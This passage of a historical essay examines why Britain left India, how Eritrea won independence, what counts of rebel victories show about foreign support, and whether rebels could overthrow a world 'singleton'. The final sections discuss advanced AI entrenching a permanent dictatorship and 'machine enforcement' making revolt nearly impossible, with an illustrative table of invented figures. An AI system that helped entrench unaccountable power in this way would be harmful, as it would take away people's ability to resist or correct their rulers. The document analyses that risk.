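In early December Attlee brought Congress and League leaders to London for talks, which failed. On 10 December 1946 the Cabinet concluded that Britain could not "put back the clock" and return to firm rule. British forces in India were not strong, and ministers thought it unfair to expect the Indian Army to keep order in what would amount to a civil war. They decided that neither the army nor the administration could enforce British rule any longer.

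Attlee replaced Wavell with Lord Mountbatten, who had commanded Allied forces in South-East Asia. Mountbatten insisted on a deadline, and on 20 February 1947 the government announced that it would hand over power by June 1948, whether or not the parties had agreed on a constitution.

Cripps defended the deadline in the House of Commons on 5 March (Hansard). He said the government's only choices were to set a date and leave, or to rebuild the services and send many more troops. He argued that the second choice would mean staying for at least fifteen to twenty years, because Indian officials would not be loyal to a government they expected to leave sooner. He also said that every Indian party would oppose staying, and that Britain was too short of workers to keep large numbers of men in India.

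Cripps had an obvious interest in making the policy look unavoidable, but the Cabinet had privately reached the same conclusion three months earlier, and Wavell had described the same two choices before that. The Conservative opposition did not propose to stay either. In their amendment, the Conservatives attacked the "arbitrary date" and the lack of protection for minorities but supported self-government "as soon as possible".

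The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Hugh Dalton, was blunter in his diary, writing that when people do not want you and you lack the force, or perhaps the will, to crush them, you can only leave. He doubted that one British person in a hundred thousand cared, as long as Indians were not attacking British people.

### Debts to India and the United States

Britain ended the war owing other countries about £3.5 billion in "sterling balances", credits in pounds that it had built up by buying goods and services it could not yet pay for. It owed about £1.3 billion of this to India (Hussain, 2025, *Decolonisation, Unstable Sovereignties and Development*). Most of India's share came from a 1939 agreement that Britain would pay most of the cost of Indian troops serving outside India. Churchill had asked whether Britain was to run up this debt defending India only "to be kicked out" afterwards.

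In December 1945 the United States agreed to lend Britain $3.75 billion. Britain owed India more than that in sterling balances, about $5.28 billion by one estimate that Hussain cites. In return for the loan, Britain promised to let holders of pounds exchange them for dollars by July 1947. It suspended the exchange after 37 days because people were selling pounds so quickly that the loan was running out.

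Britain's debt raised c, the cost of each soldier. After the 1857 rebellion, Britain had charged Indian taxpayers for most of the cost of reconquest, but in 1946 it owed India money, and every Indian party wanted the debt repaid. V, India's value to Britain, had also fallen because India accounted for a smaller share of British trade. The historian B. R. Tomlinson considers Britain's poor finances a necessary condition for the transfer of power.

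Britain's lack of dollars and workers made it hard to send another army to India, regardless of what it owed the Indians. The debt itself did not oblige Britain to leave. Attlee told his ministers in 1946 not to offer India financial concessions for a political settlement. In February 1947, British negotiators in Delhi offered to release £150 million over about four years, while the Indians wanted at least £100 million a year. Dalton told the negotiators not to "yield an inch". The day before India became independent, Britain signed an agreement that froze much of the money.

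The United States had leverage over Britain through its loan, but it was not India's patron, because the loan's conditions concerned trade and currency rather than Indian independence. The Soviet Union also opposed European empires, but no state was arming or financing Congress. India therefore won independence without a patron, though Japan had unintentionally helped by creating the Indian National Army (INA).

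### World forces, Congress or British priorities?

Grigg thinks that "world forces", not Gandhi, ended British rule. In his view, the war had left Britain bankrupt and its people absorbed in their own problems, and the only remaining superpowers, the United States and the Soviet Union, both opposed other countries' empires. He thinks any British government elected in 1945 would have had to leave India, and only when and how were undecided.

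His argument explains the timing well. Congress had been demanding independence for years, and Britain conceded it only after the war. But Britain was just as poor when it sent large reinforcements to fight communist guerrillas in Malaya in 1948. In the 1950s, as Johnson notes, it still hoped to develop its colonies in South-East Asia and Africa as part of a sterling bloc. World forces do not explain why Britain left India in 1947 but fought to stay in Malaya the next year.

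Cost explains part of the difference between India and Malaya, which had only about five million people and earned valuable dollars from rubber and tin. Malaya also had no party to match Congress, which had run most of India's provinces before the war, won two sets of elections and joined the central government in September 1946. Congress could make India ungovernable if Britain tried to stay, and was able to take over most of the country when Britain left.

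The nationalist drive towards independence, which Judith Brown traces in *Modern India*, helps to explain this second difference. John Darwin puts more weight on decisions in London. In his account, British voters wanted a welfare state and economic recovery, and India mattered less to the British economy than it once had, so Attlee's government had better uses for its money and men. In terms of the inequality, Darwin mostly describes a fall in V and a rise in r, the value of each soldier elsewhere, while Brown's history explains much of the rise in F.

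Johnson argues that these accounts complement each other, because unrest in India and new priorities in Britain together produced independence. This is persuasive, but it leaves open how each cause affected the other. Cripps described one connection in March 1947: once Britain had promised to leave, Indian officials began to look to the parties that would soon employ them, which weakened British control and made it harder to stay. Britain had made its clearest promise in 1942, when Japan was at the border. The Japanese threat thus helped to weaken these officials' loyalty even after it had passed.

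### Did the armed forces decide it?

Some writers argue that Britain left because it could no longer trust Indian soldiers and sailors, and they give the INA most of the credit. There is good evidence that the British were worried. Military plans from late 1945 assumed that everything depended on Indian troops, whose loyalty the planners could not take for granted. Auchinleck cancelled the INA officers' sentences partly because he feared a mutiny, and the navy mutinied the next month.

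But most Indian soldiers kept obeying orders. Wavell wrote in his journal on 31 December 1946 that the army "seems unaffected so far", though he doubted this could last. He and the Cabinet mainly feared that Hindu, Muslim and Sikh soldiers would take sides in a civil war, and neither cited the INA as a reason for this fear. The British left partly because they expected the army to become unreliable, but it had not yet done so. It probably would have if they had tried to stay for another twenty years against the wishes of every Indian party.

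The most popular evidence for the INA's importance is a remark that Attlee is supposed to have made in Calcutta in 1956. His host, P. B. Chakraborty, a judge who was then acting governor of West Bengal, recalled asking him why Britain had left in such a hurry when Quit India had died out long before. Attlee reportedly gave several reasons, chiefly that the INA had weakened the loyalty of Indian soldiers and sailors. When Chakraborty asked how much Gandhi had influenced the decision, Attlee reportedly answered "minimal" with a disdainful smile.

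Goradia (2022), in *Netaji, not Congress, finally won freedom*, uses this story to argue that Subhas Chandra Bose, the INA's leader, won independence. Counterview (2022) calls it apocryphal. The source is a letter by Chakraborty. A blog, getfullnews (2014), dates the letter to 30 March 1976 and says it took the letter from a 2006 newspaper. If that date is right, Chakraborty was recalling a private conversation from twenty years earlier, and Attlee, who had been dead for more than eight years, could not confirm or deny it.

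Attlee may well have said something like this, since he had good reason to think that Gandhi's campaigns had not forced his decision in 1947. But the story is weak evidence about the INA. In its recorded conclusion of December 1946, the Cabinet cited the weakness of British forces, the worn-out administration and the danger of civil war. Even if Chakraborty remembered the conversation perfectly, a retired politician's opinion about Gandhi would not show how much Congress had contributed over the previous thirty years.

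### What the war changed and what Congress had built

The war left Britain in debt and short of workers, and it stopped the recruitment of British officials. It greatly enlarged the Indian Army and gave it many more Indian officers, and when the war ended, the government had to send most of the soldiers home. The war also produced the promise of 1942 and the INA. The Muslim League grew during the war too, which made a peaceful handover to a united country much harder.

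Over decades, Congress had gained members across the country, leaders whom most Hindus accepted and experience of running provinces. Gandhi's campaigns had helped to build it into the party that won the elections. Officials and policemen could look to new employers in 1946 only because an organisation was ready to employ them. Congress's strength also explains why Britain could not stay a few more years by handing some powers to weaker or friendlier politicians.

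Without the war, Britain would probably still have left India, but later. Indians already made up a growing share of the senior services and ran most provincial affairs. But nothing in the 1930s suggested that Britain would give up its remaining powers within ten years. With money, recruits and no promise to keep, Britain might have held on into the 1950s or 1960s.

Without Congress, a poor and tired Britain might also have stayed. It would have needed fewer troops, and more of its officials would have expected a career under British rule. Local revolts would have continued, but the army had put those down before. Both guesses are uncertain because the war and the nationalist movement shaped each other for years. They suggest that the war had more influence on when Britain left, and that a promise of self-government, once made, was almost impossible to take back more because of nationalist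 organisation.

### Partition and its dead

Mountbatten arrived in March 1947 and soon decided that the parties would never agree. Ismay had thought the June 1948 deadline might be too early, but within a week of reaching India he thought it was too late. On 3 June the government announced that it would divide British India into two dominions, and Mountbatten brought the handover forward to August. The British lawyer Sir Cyril Radcliffe had about six weeks to draw the borders. Pakistan and India became independent on 14 and 15 August, before the government had published the new borders.

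Around ten million people then fled in fear across the new borders, Hindus and Sikhs to India and Muslims to Pakistan, and armed gangs attacked their trains and columns. Johnson reports that most scholars put the dead at around half a million, while The National Archives gives about one million and says that attackers raped more than 75,000 women. Nobody kept reliable records during the massacres, so the death toll is uncertain, but even the lower estimate is hundreds of times the government's count of deaths in Quit India.

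The worst killing was in the Punjab, where the army set up a special force of 55,000 men. More than 200,000 people still died there, according to the National Army Museum. The police had collapsed or joined in, so the soldiers had little warning of attacks. The Punjab had also been the Indian Army's main recruiting ground, and many of the killers were trained veterans. At the same time, the army was dividing in two, with about 260,000 men going to India and 140,000 to Pakistan. Auchinleck had said this would take three years.

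Critics blame Mountbatten's haste for much of the violence. Sir George Cunningham, governor of the North-West Frontier Province, thought the speed had made the violence enormously worse. Grigg thinks a delay would have killed even more people, because by 1947 the country was already sliding into civil war. The critics are right that a few more months might have let Britain publish the borders and move troops before the handover. But Britain was losing control of the police, as Grigg says, and may not have been able to use the extra time well.

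Hussain goes further and suggests that British financial officials used partition to protect the pound. They did take advantage of the confusion to freeze India's money. But her evidence does not show that they wanted to divide the country, since the minutes of their planning meeting in October 1946 do not mention partition.

Britain gave up both India and Pakistan, so partition left the victory over it intact, but it also meant that most of the violence Indians and Pakistanis suffered in gaining independence came from one another. The British kept their own losses low by confining their troops to barracks once they had announced the date of independence. The last British regiment sailed from Bombay on 28 February 1948, when India and Pakistan were already fighting over Kashmir.

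## After 1947: Eritrea, and the counts of rebel victories without state support

Eritrea defeated Ethiopia in 1991 after thirty years of war, and many of the Eritreans who fought believe they won without outside help. In 1952 the United Nations joined Eritrea, a former Italian colony on the Red Sea, to Ethiopia in a federation, and Emperor Haile Selassie steadily took away its self-government. In 1957 two Eritrean politicians told the United Nations that their people had lost patience and were close to revolution. Exiles in Cairo founded the Eritrean Liberation Front (ELF) in 1960, and it began fighting in September 1961.

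### Captured weapons and emigrants' money

Eritrea's reputation for self-reliance comes mainly from the Eritrean People's Liberation Front (EPLF), formed in 1973 by groups that had left the ELF. According to MERIP, a research organisation on the Middle East, the Eritreans relied mostly on captured arms and contributions from a highly organised diaspora, while most of the world ignored or opposed them. *unite eritrea*, a text by EPLF supporters, describes underground workshops and small factories in EPLF territory. They made shoes, oil lamps, cooking pots, furniture and spare parts for damaged weapons. The text is propaganda, but it makes only the modest claim that the rebels repaired weapons, not that they built them.

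Ethiopia had far richer allies. It was an American ally until army officers overthrew the emperor in 1974, and the Soviet Union then armed the new military government. The encyclopedia article *Eritrean People's Liberation Front* puts Soviet military aid from 1977 at more than $11 billion. The Eritreans captured some of the Soviet weapons in battle. Soviet aid to Ethiopia therefore helped arm them indirectly, but the Soviet Union was not their patron, since it was trying to destroy them.

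### What other states gave

Weldemichael, in *African Diplomacy of Liberation*, argues that the Eritreans would probably have lost without outside help. Syria began training and arming fighters of the Eritrean Liberation Front (ELF) in 1963. In 1965 Syrian aid allowed the ELF to equip them with AK-47 rifles and light artillery, a decade before the Soviet Union supplied the Ethiopian army with the same. Iraq trained and armed hundreds of Eritreans from 1966, and Cuba and China trained some ELF fighters. Successive Saudi kings received the ELF's chairman, who presented himself to them as a devout Islamist.

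Each of these governments had its own reasons for helping the Eritreans. Ethiopia was an ally of Israel and the United States, so Arab governments could hurt both by helping Eritrea. Somalia claimed the Ogaden, a region of Ethiopia where many Somalis lived, and it gave Eritrean activists passports from 1961. Such support could end as soon as it stopped being useful to the government providing it. China stopped supporting the Eritreans in 1972 in return for Ethiopia's support for its "One China" policy, and Cuba changed sides in 1977 after the Soviet Union did.

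Sudan, which shares a long border with Eritrea, was the most important neighbour. It gave the guerrillas refuge and supply routes beyond Ethiopia's reach, and it sheltered refugees, many of whom became guerrillas. Sudanese governments used the Eritreans to bargain with Ethiopia, which was helping rebels in southern Sudan. When these governments turned against the Eritreans, they were often too weak and corrupt to stop supplies from crossing the border. Sudan was therefore a patron in only some years.

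Patrons could also do harm. Syria and Iraq backed competing leaders inside the ELF, which broke apart in 1969. The EPLF learned from this and raised much of its money from Eritreans in Europe and North America, as the Irish had from emigrants. The EPLF drove out what remained of the ELF in 1981.

No state intervened for Eritrea as India did for Bangladesh in 1971, when the Indian army secured the new country's independence from Pakistan. That year George H. W. Bush, then American ambassador to the United Nations, told an Eritrean delegation that they needed an "African India". In 1964 the Organisation of African Unity had agreed to keep the borders that its members inherited from colonial rule. The Eritreans replied that Eritrea's own colonial border entitled it to independence, but the organisation did not acknowledge their letters.

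Weldemichael's evidence is strongest for the 1960s, when the rebels had few weapons and little chance of capturing better ones. It is weaker for the 1980s, because he writes that Arab aid continued until independence but its amount and frequency are still undisclosed. Many of his interviews are with former Eritrean officials and diplomats, who had some reason to emphasise what diplomacy achieved, just as the EPLF had reason to emphasise self-reliance. Even so, Syria and Iraq had helped to arm the rebels before the EPLF inherited the war, and that early Arab aid is enough to make Eritrea a sponsored victory by the first test. The EPLF still came closer to winning alone than most movements have.

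### Tigrayan allies and the end of Soviet aid

In 1977 Somalia invaded the Ogaden, and the Eritrean fronts captured most of Eritrea while Ethiopia was fighting the Somalis. Soviet weapons and Cuban troops helped Ethiopia expel the Somalis early in 1978. The Ethiopian army then turned north and forced the EPLF back to the mountains around Nakfa, where it dug in. This is the closest Eritrea comes to our third test. When Ethiopia had no war with Somalia and plenty of Soviet weapons, the rebels lost most of what they had gained, but Ethiopia could not defeat them in the following ten years.

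The deadlock ended in March 1988, when the EPLF destroyed the Ethiopian force facing it near Nakfa in three days. Weldemichael attributes Ethiopia's decline to several causes, including drastic aid cuts by the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Ethiopian government's execution of some senior officers for questioning how it was running the war. One of them was a capable general who had served with the force at Nakfa. Moscow was still supplying weapons in 1988, so the aid cuts probably contributed less to that defeat than to Ethiopia's failure to recover from it.

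The EPLF also had an ally inside Ethiopia, the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which was fighting the same government in the province south of Eritrea. The EPLF had trained and armed the TPLF since the 1970s. The two quarrelled in the mid-1980s but resumed full cooperation a month after the victory near Nakfa. When the Ethiopian army threatened to recover its losses in Tigray, the EPLF sent infantry and mechanised units to help. The TPLF was not a foreign patron, because it was not a state and at first the EPLF supplied weapons to it. But it raised F, the number of troops Ethiopia needed, by keeping much of the army busy outside Eritrea.

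Eritrean troops captured the port of Massawa in February 1990 and Asmara, the capital, on 24 May 1991. Within days a coalition led by the TPLF took Addis Ababa, with elite EPLF units at the front.

The holding-cost inequality fits this ending badly, because Ethiopia's military government never decided that Eritrea was too expensive to hold. Britain left Ireland and India while it still had armies there, but Ethiopia's military government fought until its army collapsed. The new Ethiopian government decided to let Eritrea go, and the EPLF had prepared for that decision years in advance. It helped Ethiopian rebels only if they recognised Eritrea's right to self-determination. The TPLF had originally wanted independence for Tigray, but the EPLF pressed it to aim at governing all of Ethiopia, since a separate Tigray could not have agreed to Eritrea's departure on Ethiopia's behalf.

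That agreement mattered because neither the United Nations nor the Organisation of African Unity would observe a referendum on independence without Ethiopia's consent. The EPLF made consent easier by delaying the vote for two years and by promising Ethiopia access to the Red Sea, which reduced what Ethiopia stood to lose (V). Eritreans voted overwhelmingly for independence in 1993.

The Oromo Liberation Front's war against the same government in south-west Ethiopia shows that the government's loss of Soviet aid was not enough by itself for rebels to win. The EPLF had trained and armed the Oromo rebels, but in 1990 it still had to send two expeditions to rescue them after Ethiopian troops and southern Sudanese rebels trapped them from both sides. The comparison is not exact, because the Oromo rebels were a weaker organisation and much farther from the EPLF's bases, but the same cuts in Soviet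 aid helped them far less than they helped the Eritreans.

### How Record and the Dupuy Institute disagree

Some researchers have tried to settle the question by counting cases. Jeffrey Record's *Beating Goliath* covers eleven wars, from the American Revolution to the Iraq War that began in 2003, and finds that external assistance correlates more consistently with rebel success than any other explanation. *The Proverbial Contest* (2007), Small Wars Journal's review of the book, notes that Record also concludes that such help does not guarantee success.

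The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history with statistics, reached almost the opposite conclusion. Its director, Lawrence, in *Third-Party Insurgencies*, reports that outside support was not a primary driver of rebel success. His sample includes almost every large insurgency since the Second World War and many small ones. The text gives the number of cases as 89 in one place and 83 in another, and the table adds up to 83. Two of these are cases to which the question of outside support did not apply. The others divide as follows:

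| Outside support for the rebels | Rebels won | Rebels lost | No clear winner | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primarily indigenous | 7 | 11 | 5 | 30% |
| Some | 18 | 20 | 6 | 41% |
| Considerable | 5 | 9 | 0 | 36% |

The institute found no correlation in the whole sample, among the 62 clear insurgencies left after excluding peacekeeping operations and other interventions, or among the 36 insurgencies against foreign forces.

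Record and Lawrence disagree less than they seem to. Of the 30 rebel victories in the table, 23 (77 per cent) had at least some outside support, so Record is right that most winners had help. But so did 29 of the 40 losers (73 per cent). Record mostly studied wars that great powers had lost, which can show what the winners had in common but not whether the losers had it too.

Lawrence's table also does not prove that support makes no difference. Only 23 cases were primarily indigenous. If we treat them as a random sample, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 51 per cent, so support could matter a good deal or not at all. The groups may also differ in other ways. Reider cites a study by Idean Salehyan and two colleagues which found that foreign states tend to support moderately strong rebels more than very strong or very weak ones. If the strongest groups often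 fight alone, their victories will make support look less useful than it is.

The seven wins are therefore good evidence that rebels can succeed with little foreign help, but weak evidence of how often they do. "Primarily indigenous" is broader than "unsponsored", because it may include rebels who received a few weapons from a foreign state. A coder could put Eritrea in either of the first two rows, depending on whether they relied on MERIP's description or Weldemichael's.

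### Smaller and larger counts

Reider cites a study of twelve civil wars in the 1970s, from the work of Rex Brynen, that is much less encouraging for rebels without a patron. Outside actors supported the rebels in 42 per cent of the wars, and those wars accounted for 83 per cent of the rebel victories. With only twelve wars, the percentages must mean that all five supported rebellions won and only one of the other seven did.

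Ben Connable and Martin Libicki of RAND, an American research institute, studied 89 insurgencies. Reider reports that state-sponsored rebels won twice as often as they lost, counting only wars with a clear result. Rebels whose sponsors withdrew completely won once for every four defeats. These rebels had come to depend on a patron and then lost it, which is different from never having had one.

RAND and the institute each count 89 cases, but the two sets differ. Fabius Maximus' *A look at the history of victories over insurgents* (2010) explains that Libicki took an existing list of conflicts, extended it to 2008 and removed 51 that he classed as coups or spontaneous insurrections. Removing them makes sense in a study of long guerrilla wars, but it could exclude unsponsored victories, because a sudden rising may bring down a government before any foreign state has time to help.

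Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson covered a longer period, studying 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. By Reider's account, they found that substantial external support reduced the likelihood of a government victory by 87 per cent. Their result measures how much support helped, so we cannot use it to count the rebels who won without any. Reider also cites a study of 30 insurgencies in which "tangible support" perfectly predicted who won. The term meant the rebels' ability to obtain recruits, money, supplies and refuge, which they could get from their own people as well as from a foreign state. The EPLF's captured weapons would also count. The study therefore shows that rebels need resources, but it provides little evidence on whether they need a patron.

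India's campaigns were mostly unarmed, so studies of insurgency leave them out. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 armed and unarmed campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53 per cent succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Aid from foreign governments improved the chances of violent campaigns but made no clear difference to nonviolent ones, few of which received any. By this count, victories without a foreign sponsor are fairly common among unarmed movements.

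Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its full aim within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. How India is classified depends heavily on such a rule. Quit India peaked in August 1942 and Britain left five years later, so the campaign would be a failure if counted on its own. Gandhi's earlier campaigns would also count as failures, even though they helped Congress.

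### What the codes leave out

We can learn little about Haiti, Ireland and India from most of these samples. The Dupuy Institute's sample starts after 1945, which excludes Haiti and Ireland, and India had no major insurgency against the British after that date. Chenoweth and Stephan's starts in 1900, almost a century after Haiti became independent.

A coder using the definitions here would class Haiti as a sponsored victory and Ireland and India as unsponsored ones. These codes would be accurate but would leave out much of the explanation, including yellow fever for Haiti, strikes in Britain for Ireland, and Britain's debts for India. For Eritrea, a dataset would likewise record Syria's rifles but not Gorbachev's cuts. "No external support" means only that nobody gave the rebels anything. The ruler may still have been fighting a rival, losing its garrison to disease or running out of money.

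Some nonviolent successes have the same problem. Czechoslovakia's communist government gave up power in late 1989 after a few weeks of mostly peaceful demonstrations. No foreign army helped the demonstrators. The crowds were large and well organised, but the Soviet Union, which had crushed reform there in 1968, no longer wanted to pay for an empire in Eastern Europe.

Datasets can also miss foreign patrons. According to *The Impact of External Support on Intrastate Conflict*, most of the literature sets a much higher threshold for external support, such as direct military intervention. By that standard, Eritrea would count as a victory without state support, since Syria and Iraq sent weapons and instructors but no troops.

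Coding a rebellion as foreign-supported does not show whether the help was still arriving when the rebels won. A dataset would count Algeria as a sponsored victory, although France had cut off most of the aid before it left. Record, in an article quoted at length in Miller (2006), *what allows insurgencies to succeed*, adds that the rebels were very short of weapons until 1956, when Morocco and Tunisia became independent and began to let Arab military aid through. By 1960 France had 500,000 troops in Algeria, and only a few thousand rebel fighters were still active inside the country. Most of the others were stuck in Tunisia.

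Comparing periods is one way to look for the pressures that these codes miss. Butler (2009), in *Why Foreign Counterinsurgency Campaigns Fail*, used a dataset of wars between states and peoples outside their borders. The foreign powers won about 86 per cent of their campaigns against rebels from 1816 to 1945, but only five of seventeen from 1945 to 1997, and they often lost in territories where they had won easily before. Butler argues that colonial peoples had learned from the Second World War that their rulers could lose. The rivalry between the superpowers and the United Nations' support for self-determination then made it harder for those rulers to use force.

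His count of rebel victories is probably a little high. He treats Western Sahara as a defeat for Morocco, which still controls most of the territory, so it would not be a success by the definition used here. Counting that case as a loss would still leave the rebels with eleven wins out of seventeen. The change in the rebels' success rate is too large to be an accident of coding, though it has several possible causes. Nationalist parties were better organised after 1945, European governments were poorer and automatic rifles were easier to get.

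From 1816 to 1945 the great powers competed with one another and fought two world wars, yet they defeated about six in every seven of the revolts in Butler's figures. These results fit poorly with the idea that rebels win because their rulers have rivals. For most of that time the rivals agreed that colonies were legitimate, and they had colonies of their own to protect. Sometimes they helped one another suppress revolts, as at Singapore in 1915.

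## Revolt under a singleton

Every ruler in Butler's figures had rivals of some kind, though those rivals sometimes helped it. No count of past revolts can therefore show how a ruler without rivals would fare. Most of those who have written about such a ruler are philosophers, economists and AI researchers, and they have had to rely more on argument than evidence.

### Bostrom's definition and its catch

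In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as having a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

Under this definition, a singleton could be a world dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. Bostrom imagines a machine that keeps the peace and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could solve problems that separate states may be unable to solve, such as arms races. He also thinks intelligent life from Earth will more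 likely than not form a singleton eventually.

This definition rules out a successful revolt. If a singleton can prevent every internal threat, then any government that falls to rebels was never a singleton, and no evidence from Haiti, Ireland or India could show that one can be overthrown. The useful question is whether a government that had outlasted all its rivals would also be safe from its own subjects.

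Bostrom writes that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies became good enough to stop internal challenges from emerging. He also thinks wider use of cryptography could make it harder for a highly centralised singleton to form. A world government with the police and soldiers of 1857 would probably not meet his definition of a singleton, however few rivals it had.

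Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a blog post, objects that no agency could prevent every threat to itself, because none could prevent the end of the universe. The post is about threats that would destroy every possible agency whatever it did, and it points out that no agency could cause such a threat, so a revolt cannot be one. But the objection is a good reason to treat safety from revolt as a matter of degree. A government might be able to put down a rising in one province but not in ten at once.

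### What rebels lose when there is no outside

Bostrom lists several ways other states limit the damage a bad government can do. They may overtake it economically, invade it or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may reach it, and more successful societies may inspire its people to reform or revolt. None of this would happen under a bad singleton, though a good one might preserve different societies within itself as a safeguard.

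Rebels have depended heavily on places outside the ruler's control. Spain gave the rebels of Saint-Domingue weapons and a safe border, and Eritrean supply lines ran through Sudan. The Irish raised millions by selling bonds to emigrants outside the jurisdiction of the British police. A world government would be able to arrest a bond seller in Boston as easily as one in Ireland.

Under a singleton, no foreign patron could exist, so rebels would have to win without one. An epidemic or a revolt in another province could still help them by weakening the government while it was fighting them.

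### Caplan on rivals and succession

The economist Bryan Caplan applies a similar argument to totalitarian government in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. In excerpts on Econlib (2005), Caplan begins with how briefly the main totalitarian regimes lasted. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

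Caplan suspects luck, because he thinks the decisive problem is succession and that a world government could solve it. A regime lasts only if its next leaders want to preserve it. While freer countries exist, a totalitarian state must keep up with them, which means exposing its future leaders to outside influences that may weaken their faith in it. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government and the great technological danger is anything that helps solve succession.

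Caplan's argument is about leaders' beliefs rather than the limits on their resources that the holding-cost inequality describes. His argument fits the end of the Soviet empire better than it fits Ireland or India, where British ministers gave way mainly because they were short of troops, money and public support. Mack thought that leaders would quarrel over an expensive war in any international setting. He and Caplan could both be right, since a ruling elite can still believe in the system while disagreeing about who should pay for it.

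Rivals can also strengthen a ruler. Herb Kahler, a reader who commented on Caplan's excerpts, pointed out that a would-be world dictator would have no external enemy to justify extraordinary powers. Britain's experience in India in 1942 supports his point, since the war with Japan made it easier to suppress the Quit India movement. A world government could still accuse some of its subjects of plotting against the rest, but it could not invoke the threat of foreign invasion.

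Caplan later estimated on Econlib (2008) that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand. He thought that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes might persuade countries to unite under such a government, but added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, agrees that a global totalitarian regime could easily outlast all earlier ones. But it puts the chance that a world government would become totalitarian within a century or two, even if one already existed, at far less than 50 per cent.

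### Lock-in

Later writers call this kind of permanence "lock-in". The online essay *Here Are The Pathways* defines it as some feature of the world, usually a bad one, becoming stable for centuries or longer. A world tyranny that nobody could overthrow would be an example.

*Stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to war with other states, resistance at home and failed successions. It argues that advanced AI could help a dictator with all three. He could use better weapons to defeat other states, use surveillance to find anyone gaining power at home, and instruct an AI system to go on pursuing his goals after his death. Engineers already use error correction to stop stored data from changing over time, and similar methods might keep the system's goals constant. Caplan's ageing regime would then not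 need to find loyal successors.

80,000 Hours estimates the risk of stable totalitarianism at below 1 per cent over roughly the next century. Caplan's estimate is 5 per cent over a thousand years, or about half a percentage point per century if the risk is spread evenly. The two figures are therefore closer than they look, though they are based on different definitions of the danger and both are largely guesses. 80,000 Hours says its estimate is low partly because it expects people everywhere to resist. That is a good reason to doubt that a dictator will conquer the world, but a much weaker reason to expect him to fall afterwards.

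### The holding cost without rivals

A ruler stays in a territory while V > F × (c + r), where V is the territory's value to the ruler, F is the number of troops needed to hold it, c is the cost of each soldier, and r is what each soldier would be worth elsewhere. The numbers in this table are invented, and V is 100 in every row.

| Situation | F | c | r | Holding cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
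| Ordinary year | 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 60 | Ruler stays |
| War with a rival | 40 | 1 | 2 | 120 | Ruler leaves |
| Mutiny by local recruits | 80 | 1 | 0.5 | 120 | Ruler leaves |
| No rivals or other commitments | 40 | 1 | 0 | 40 | Ruler stays |
| No rivals, mutiny | 80 | 1 | 0 | 80 | Ruler stays |
| No rivals, mutiny and disease | 80 | 1.5 | 0 | 120 | Ruler leaves |
| No rivals, mutiny, machine enforcement | 80 | 0.2 | 0 | 16 | Ruler stays |

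With r at 0.5, the ruler can use up to 66 soldiers before it has to leave. With r at zero, it can use almost 100. Losing its rivals thus raises the limit by about half, which makes revolt harder but not hopeless. To push out a ruler without rivals by numbers alone, the rebels would have to make it use more than two and a half times the 40 soldiers it uses in an ordinary year. By David's figures, the revolt of 1857 made Britain raise its European garrison in India to about 2.3 times its earlier size. In Indochina, the French force grew more than thirteenfold.

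Machine enforcement changes the result far more than the absence of rivals does. If each machine cost 0.2, the ruler could afford almost 500, or 12.5 times the ordinary garrison. The rebels would need to cause an increase like the one in Indochina before the ruler would even consider leaving.

Even without rivals, r would rarely fall to zero, because a soldier could always be doing civilian work or guarding another province. Sir Henry Wilson was desperately short of battalions in 1920, and most of the demands on his army came from people Britain already ruled, including its own workers. A world government would have many more provinces to watch. Suppose its army has 120 soldiers and a mutinous province takes 80 to hold. It could hold one such province but not two, which would take 160. Rebels who managed to rise in different provinces at the same time could therefore give each other some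 of the help that a rival's war once gave. Harry Boland hoped for something like this when he called India and Egypt Ireland's allies.

The absence of rivals would also lower V. Britain valued Irish ports partly because an enemy might use them, and a world government would have no such enemy. If V fell from 100 to 70, a mutiny with a holding cost of 80 would be enough to drive the ruler out.

However, a singleton that let a province become fully independent would create a potential rival and stop being a singleton, whereas Britain could leave India and remain a great power. If the government valued its supremacy at another 50, V would rise from 100 to 150, and the government would stay despite both mutiny and disease. It would have a strong reason to offer autonomy instead, with local control of schools and taxes but no separate army. Such a settlement would resemble Egypt's independence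 in 1922 more than India's in 1947, so it would not count as a success by the definition used for the other cases.

### Weaknesses of a world government run by people

A human world government would still have to recruit its soldiers, police and officials from the people it ruled, so Robinson's theory would apply to it fully. It could use recruits from one region against another, as Britain did in 1857. This would work only as long as people in different regions did not sympathise with one another, and living under the same ruler would give them a shared grievance.

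But a world government's recruits would also have less reason to desert. By 1946 the British doubted how long Indian soldiers and policemen would obey, largely because everyone knew Britain was leaving. A world government would never have to announce that it was leaving, so its officials would have little reason to please a future employer.

A lack of money could still constrain a world government. Britain borrowed from other countries to fight its wars and was then short of dollars to repay them. A world government would have no foreign creditors, so it would be free from the kind of pressure the United States put on the Dutch over Indonesia, but it also could not borrow abroad in an emergency. It would have to raise all its money from its own subjects, so a widespread tax strike would hurt it directly.

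Disease would probably help rebels less than it did in Saint-Domingue. A vaccine now protects soldiers against yellow fever, and a government could avoid many other local diseases by recruiting its garrison in the province, though it would then depend on soldiers who knew the rebels and might sympathise with them. A new epidemic could still kill soldiers everywhere, but it would also kill rebels unless they had some immunity.

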